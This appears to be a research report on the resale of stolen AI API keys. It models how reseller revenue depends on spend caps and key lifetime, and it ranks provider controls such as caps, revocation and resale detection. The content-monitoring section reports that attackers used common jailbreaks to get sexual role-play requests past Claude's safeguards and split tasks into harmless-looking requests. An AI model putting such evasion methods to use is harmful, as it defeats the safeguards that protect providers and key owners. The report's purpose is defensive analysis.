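The second view is weak on what harmful users would do without stolen access. No public case yet documents the full path from a stolen key to an attack on a real victim. If the users who most worry investigators would switch to open-weight models within a day of losing stolen access, that access adds little to the harm they do. It makes the most difference for users who need a better model than any they could download.

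The two views can both be right about the same gateway. Misuse of a service with 890 students and ten extortionists is mostly billing fraud if measured by number of customers, but possibly not if measured by harm.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Investigators who seize a gateway could learn a lot by counting customers instead of calls and checking what each customer did with the answers. They would need a large sample. If one customer in 1,000 plans serious harm, there is a 41% chance that a service with 900 customers has none. If investigators found none among 900, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300, at the usual 95% confidence level.

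Providers could learn more from their own records. Suppose stolen and relayed accounts make up 2% of a provider's traffic. If they also make up 2% of the serious misuse it confirms, people with harmful aims don't favor such access, which supports the billing-fraud view. If they make up 20%, misuse is ten times as common there as in the provider's traffic overall. Their true share of misuse could be higher than the confirmed share, because a gateway that mixes many customers' requests makes individual misuse harder to spot.

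Records of bans would be more direct evidence of motive. A provider could check how many of a gateway's customers it had previously banned for breaking its rules, how many lived in countries it doesn't serve, and how many could have bought the same access legally. The last group probably wanted a discount, although some may have been hiding from the provider.

The most useful evidence would come from tracking what users do after a gateway closes. Those who wanted to save money can be expected to move to another cheap seller, a cheaper model or an official plan. If harmful users quickly resume the same activity elsewhere, that would support the billing-fraud view. If they stop, or switch to a weaker model and achieve less, stolen access was giving them something they couldn't easily replace.

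## Which provider controls raise the cost of stolen access

Providers can make stolen access less profitable without knowing why people buy it. In the first section's formula, *R* = *s* × min(*B*, *r* × *T*), a reseller's revenue depends on the share of list price collected (*s*), the spend cap (*B*), the daily use (*r*) and the credential lifetime (*T*). Most controls lower *B*, *r* or *T*, which reduces the victim's loss but doesn't always raise the price buyers pay.

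### When a shorter lifetime raises the price

This example assumes that a reseller pays $50 for a stolen key that supports $10,000 of use a day at list price, and collects 5% of that. Two realistic key lifetimes come from Permiso's bait key, which AWS blocked 42 days after the first misuse and about 35 hours after heavy use began. A two-hour lifetime would reflect a fast response. The last column divides $50 by the list-price value of the use the key delivers, which gives the lowest fraction of list price at which the reseller breaks even.

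| Situation | Use at list price | Reseller's revenue at 5% | Break-even price, as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked after 42 days | $420,000 | $21,000 | 0.01% |
| Blocked after 35 hours | $14,583 | $729 | 0.3% |
| Blocked after 2 hours | $833 | $42 | 6% |
| $200 cap, with any of these lifetimes | $200 | $10 | 25% |

With the cap, the lifetime makes no difference because the key reaches $200 in 29 minutes. (A monthly cap resets, so a theft that lasted from 25 June to 6 August, as Permiso's did, could draw $200 in each of three months.)

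Blocking the key after 35 hours instead of 42 days saves the victim about $405,000, but it has almost no effect on the buyer because the reseller can still make a large profit at 5% of list price. At that price, a $50 key has to deliver $1,000 of use, valued at list price, to cover its cost. Controls therefore mainly reduce the victim's losses unless they stop a key before it delivers that much, which forces the reseller to charge more, find cheaper keys or give up.

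The $50 is an assumption, and people who collect keys from public code may pay nothing for them. But a gateway that sells $10,000 of use a day would need 50 capped keys every day, instead of one every 42 days, and that extra demand should raise the price of keys. Buyers could still avoid the increase by switching to a service like Poison Claude, which charged 5-15% of list price for access paid for with promotional credits and so would undercut a gateway that had to charge 25%.

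### Revoking leaked keys

Automatic revocation shortens *T*. AWS scans for exposed keys and quarantines them, and Google blocks Gemini access for keys that it finds have leaked. Google promises faster blocking for its new "auth keys", which belong to a specific software identity and by default work only with Gemini.

A key can keep working for minutes after it is deleted. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials in which Leon deleted an ordinary Google key, then sent three to five requests a second until they stopped succeeding. The last successful request came 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes, because deletions take effect at different times across Google's servers. The new Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and another type of Google credential in about five seconds, so Google's size doesn't make the long delay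 unavoidable. Google closed his report as "won't fix".

At $10,000 a day, 23 minutes of extra use costs $160. Some thefts run up charges much faster. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Rod Danan, who runs a small company called Prentus, saw $5,000 of new charges within five minutes. If those charges appeared as the use occurred, 23 minutes at that rate would cost $23,000.

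Providers also have to block a key once they detect fraud on it. According to one user's complaint, collected by dev.ua, Google detected fraud at $975, sent a single email at 11 pm and let the bill reach $18,596. Pausing the key at $975 would have prevented 95% of that loss.

Thieves adapt by working quickly. The operator that hrbrmstr watched tested each stolen credential within ten seconds. Thieves can also use keys copied by malware, which never appear in the public places that providers scan. Blocks can also break honest users' software. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer complains that Google let him create only the new type of key after a leak, and that this stopped an app from working on the day its testers were due to start.

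### Spend caps and default quotas

A cap sets *B*, while a low quota limits *r*. Google introduced several caps in 2026, and their details matter a great deal.

Google's *Billing* gives a monthly spending limit for each tier of Gemini customer. A new paying account can spend $250. The limit rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed. Google moves accounts up automatically. Payments for any Google Cloud product count, so a company that pays $50 a month for maps would reach the top tier in 20 months without using an AI model.

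Attackers' spending can raise the victim's own spending limit. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer named Davies whose account was in the $2,000 tier when attackers started using it. Their use pushed the account past the $1,000 threshold, and Google automatically raised the limit to at least $20,000. By the time Davies saw a budget alert the next morning, Google had charged his card A$10,000, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to support. A limit that rises with stolen spending gives very little protection, but Google told The Register that it would keep the automatic increases.

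Customers can set lower limits themselves. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for individual projects, which Google customers use to divide their work. The caps act with a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything used in that time. This adds $69 to the $200 in the worked example, and would add $10,000 at the rate Danan saw. A developer asking for prepaid billing in *Feature Request* called the delay an "unacceptable financial risk" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered prepaid credits.

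Google then made prepayment the default for new Gemini customers. Their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero, so a thief can spend little more than the balance plus any automatic top-ups. Customers can also limit those top-ups.

Google Cloud added a broader version of the project cap in July, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported its full release in November. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. The cap uses costs estimated at list price, so it can act before the final bill, but the customer still pays for any spending above the cap.

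These caps leave gaps that allow large thefts. Customers who pay by invoice, as big companies often do, can't use Google's Gemini caps. An intruder who controls a whole cloud account may be able to lift the cap. A cap on one project also doesn't cover the method Duggan described, in which attackers link their own projects to a victim's billing account. Google's tier limits do cover that method for Gemini, because they apply to the whole billing account.

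The main drawback of a spending cap for honest users is that it can shut down their app, either because they had a busy month or because a thief used up the allowance. Companies that spend heavily need high caps, so thieves have a reason to target their keys.

No one has published a count of thefts before and after a provider introduced a cap, so the argument for caps relies on arithmetic and victims' stories.

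### Keys limited to one model, network or app

A restricted key lowers *r*, often to zero. Google customers can limit a key to certain services, internet addresses, websites or apps. AWS customers can block certain users from certain models, or set limits for a whole organisation. Nearly all of Danan's $10,138 bill came from video and image models he had never used, so limiting his key to Maps would have prevented those charges.

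Restrictions by location are less reliable. Leon says the website restriction can be bypassed. Limiting a key to certain IP addresses is stronger but doesn't suit a mobile app whose users connect from everywhere. It also fails when thieves send requests through the owner's server, as they did with Davies. They found a web service he had published months earlier, which attached his key to every request they sent.

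Each restriction takes work to set up, and a mistake can break an app, so many developers will keep a new key's default settings. This makes the provider's choice of defaults important.

### How Maps keys gained access to Gemini

Google's ordinary API keys had a bad default, because new keys were unrestricted unless the developer changed them. Google also didn't warn developers that enabling Gemini would make their published Maps keys work for Gemini too. Leon found 2,863 exposed keys, whose owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before Gemini's API existed.

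Leon reported the problem in November 2025. Google first said that the keys were behaving as intended, then reclassified the report as a bug after he showed that Google's own keys were affected. It began blocking the exposed keys he had found, but hadn't finished fixing the underlying problem when Truffle Security published his findings in February 2026.

Customers reported large bills in the meantime. The Mexican team that lost $82,314 in two days normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Truffle Security heard from a Canadian business owner with a $10,000 bill and a developer who mentioned one of $1 million. These are the victims' accounts, and some don't show how the thief got the key. Google told The Register that most such cases came from keys leaked in places like GitHub, and that the whole industry had the problem.

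On 7 May 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted API keys that had long gone unused. On 19 June, 210 days after Leon's report, it began refusing all unrestricted keys. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a Brazilian family with a tyre shop says that thieves ran up a $14,000 bill nine days before the June deadline.

The new default shifts the work of protecting a key from thousands of customers to one company, but honest customers have to replace old keys or lose service. The change should be easy to evaluate. Repeating Leon's scan on web pages collected after June would show how many published keys still reach Gemini, and comparing theft reports would show whether thieves moved to other keys.

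### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after an hour limits *T* even if nobody notices the theft. At $10,000 of usage a day, a thief could use $417 in that hour, less than the $1,000 of usage that a $50 key has to provide. Expiry would be especially useful against forgotten keys, since GitGuardian found that most of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

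Cloud platforms already issue temporary credentials to software, but many developers prefer a long-lived key because they can paste it into a program and forget it. Almost all the thefts that Permiso saw at its clients began with an exposed long-lived key. That suggests temporary credentials would have prevented many of them, although an unknown number of the thieves might have found another way in.

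An intruder on an infected machine can renew credentials the same way the owner's software does. Thieves can also steal login sessions, as UNC6993 did with its fake portal. For honest users, renewal adds a step that can fail and stop the app.

### Approval before a model is switched on

Requiring approval keeps *r* at zero in accounts that have never used AI. AWS had a weak version of this control in 2024, a form that required customers to give their organisation's name, website and reason for wanting a model. Permiso saw thieves complete the form, sometimes with software. If the account's owner had already completed it, the thieves reused the owner's answers. Thieves at Permiso's honeypot often entered the same Brazilian website, a pattern that a provider could have noticed across unrelated accounts.

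Approval would be stronger if it came from someone the intruder can't impersonate, such as a billing contact who has to confirm through a separate channel. The same check could apply to requests for a higher quota, which AWS says some thieves make. It would delay honest customers only when they start using AI or need a higher quota. Thieves would probably respond by choosing accounts where AI is already on, so the control would do much more to protect customers who don't use AI than to reduce the total supply of stolen access.

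### Detecting resale from traffic

Providers can detect a gateway from its traffic. Nearly all of Permiso's 75,000 prompts came from one internet address, and Unit 42 linked malicious calls to domains running relay software. A provider that sees the same source behind many accounts can block those accounts together, which shortens *T* for the whole pool.

Only the provider can compare activity across accounts, because a customer who uses AWS's detection service can't see what is happening in other accounts. Gateways respond by spreading requests over more accounts and addresses, and the projects Hou and colleagues studied show that software for rotating accounts is easy to find.

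The biggest drawback of detection is its mistakes. If 100 of a million accounts are hijacked, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts would flag about 1,000 honest customers, who would make up 92% of everyone flagged. Legitimate companies also route many users through one server, and METR's own experiments produced traffic heavy enough to hide a theft.

*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November, Google's anti-hijacking system mistakenly suspended the account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google admitted the error and said it was unrelated to his use of AI, but developers worried that they could lose their email and photos by using Gemini. A provider could reduce the harm from mistaken suspensions by instead limiting a suspicious account to its usual spending until the owner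 responds. This limit would be a minor inconvenience to most honest users but would deprive a thief of most of the account's value.

### Identity checks and content monitoring

Identity checks do little against a hijacked account, because its real owner has already passed them. They mainly raise the cost of accounts that resellers create. Phone verification made fake accounts more expensive in the earlier price studies, and Anthropic's ID checks led suppliers to recruit people in poorer countries to pass them. If created accounts become expensive, more buyers may want stolen ones, which would let resellers charge a higher *s*. Identity checks could therefore make misuse more expensive overall while making theft more profitable. They also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

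Content monitoring responds to what people use the access for. If a provider blocks an account because of its prompts, *T* falls. If the model refuses more often, the user pays more for each useful answer. At 10 cents a request, an answer costs 40 cents when the model refuses three requests in four, and $1 when it refuses nine in ten. Someone using the model for homework still pays 10 cents. Of the eight controls, this is the only one that raises the price mainly for prohibited uses.

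Its effect in practice is harder to establish. The operator using Permiso's key used common jailbreaks to get tens of thousands of sexual role-play requests past Claude's safeguards. When Permiso shared the logs, Anthropic said it knew about the techniques and was working on fixes. Attackers can also divide a task into harmless-looking requests or move to an open-weight model. Honest users lose some privacy, and the model may refuse security researchers' legitimate work.

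### Who pays for stolen use

Providers choose most of these defaults, but account holders get the bill when the defaults fail. Suppose thieves use $10,000 of inference that costs the provider $4,000 to serve. If the victim pays in full, the provider makes $6,000, and its reasons to prevent the theft are indirect, such as keeping customers, avoiding disputes and freeing capacity for other users. If the provider refunds everything, it loses $4,000, so preventing the theft is worth that much to it. It breaks even if it refunds 60%.

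The $4,000 is an assumption, and there is no evidence that any provider tolerates theft for the income. Google's spending on new keys and caps suggests that the indirect reasons have some influence. Still, its refunds have been unpredictable. When The Register reported Danan's case, Google had told him that it found no evidence of fraud and had refused him a refund. It then reimbursed both customers who had spoken on the record. Victims whose cases get no press coverage may be less likely to get their money back.

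US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the losses from card fraud and have a direct reason to detect it. Someone whose API key is stolen depends much more on the provider's policy. Refunds should be cheaper for AI providers than for shops, because a provider that refunds stolen inference loses only the cost of serving it, whereas a merchant whose payment is reversed has lost the goods.

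Google has accepted this kind of risk before, offering to cover unauthorised cryptocurrency mining for customers who enrolled in the premium tier of its security service (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). Google ran the detection and had to pay when it failed, so Google had a reason to make it work. The offer excluded customers without the premium service, who were probably less well protected.

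Full refunds could make customers careless with their keys. A fairer split might charge the victim up to one normal month's spending and make the provider cover the rest. The Mexican team would then have owed another $180 instead of $82,314. This split wouldn't directly reduce the thief's income, but it would give Google a strong reason to stop the next theft early.

### Ranking the controls

This section ranks controls by how much each should raise the price of misuse through stolen access. The ranking is based mostly on reasoning, because no provider has published a controlled comparison.

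| Rank | Control | Term it changes | Reduction in victims' losses | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low spend caps and quotas that don't rise automatically | *B*, *r* | Very large for small accounts | Arithmetic and victims' reports |
| 2 | Keys restricted by default | *r* | Large | A count of exposed keys, but no count after the fix |
| 3 | Short-lived credentials | *T* | Large | Reasoning |
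| 4 | Detection of resale across accounts | *T* for many keys at once | Moderate to large | Reasoning, and Twitter's purge of fake accounts |
| 5 | Revocation of leaked keys | *T* | Large | Measured lifetimes and deletion delays |
| 6 | Content monitoring | *T*, and the cost of a useful answer | Small | Individual cases |
| 7 | Approval before first use | *r* | Large for companies that don't use AI | One weak form that thieves completed |
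| 8 | Identity verification | Possibly raises *s* | Little or none | Studies of other kinds of account |

Caps rank first because they limit the use of every stolen credential, however it was stolen and even if nobody notices. Restricted keys could reasonably rank first for large companies, because their caps have to be high. Revocation is the best-measured control but ranks only fifth, because it raises the buyer's price only when it happens within a few hours. It would rank second or third if the controls were ranked only by their effect on victims' losses.

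Content monitoring is the hardest control to rank. It may belong near the top if the aim is to stop a few dangerous users rather than to shrink the trade, because those users wouldn't avoid it by switching to cheaper access through promotional credits or shared plans.

### Measuring controls with test purchases

Regular test purchases of stolen inference could replace much of this reasoning with data. Researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts learned far more from how many of the accounts worked than from the advertised price.

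An independent team could buy a small amount of access every month from the same 20 or 30 sellers. For each purchase, it would record the price, check which model answered and note how much use it got before the access failed. The most useful figure would be the price per dollar of use delivered. Suppose a seller charges $10 for $100 of use, but half the accounts fail after $20. The average purchase delivers $60 of use, so the real price is about 17 cents per dollar. If a new control cuts the average to $25, the real price rises to 40 cents, even though the advertised price is still $10.

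Small samples could detect large changes. If the share of accounts that fail within a week rose from 30% to 60%, buying about 42 accounts before the change and 42 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $10 each, the 84 accounts would cost $840.

The team would also need a comparison, since prices can rise for reasons unrelated to the control. Suppose Google introduces a control and the real price of stolen Gemini access rises from 10 to 16 cents, while the price of stolen Claude access rises from 10 to 11. The control probably added about 5 cents. If buyers switching from Gemini to Claude pushed up Claude's price, the true effect could be larger.

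The team would learn much more from the purchases if providers cooperated. It could send a distinctive prompt through each seller and ask the provider which account the prompt arrived from. The provider could then say whether the access came from a hijacked account, a free credit or a shared subscription, which the team can't tell from the price alone. The provider could also warn the account's owner.

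Such purchases pay criminals, and each test prompt may add to a victim's bill. The team would need legal advice and the providers' permission, as the Twitter researchers had. It should keep its prompts short, and the providers should refund the victims. Sellers might also recognise regular testers and give them better accounts, so the team would have to change its identities and payment methods.

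Providers could measure credential lifetime without buying anything. They could plant their own decoy keys in public code, apps and infected test machines, then record how long each key lasted and how much use it supplied. Permiso did this once, with one key on one cloud. Repeating it every month with several kinds of key would show whether *T* is falling and whether thieves are moving to the places where keys last longest.
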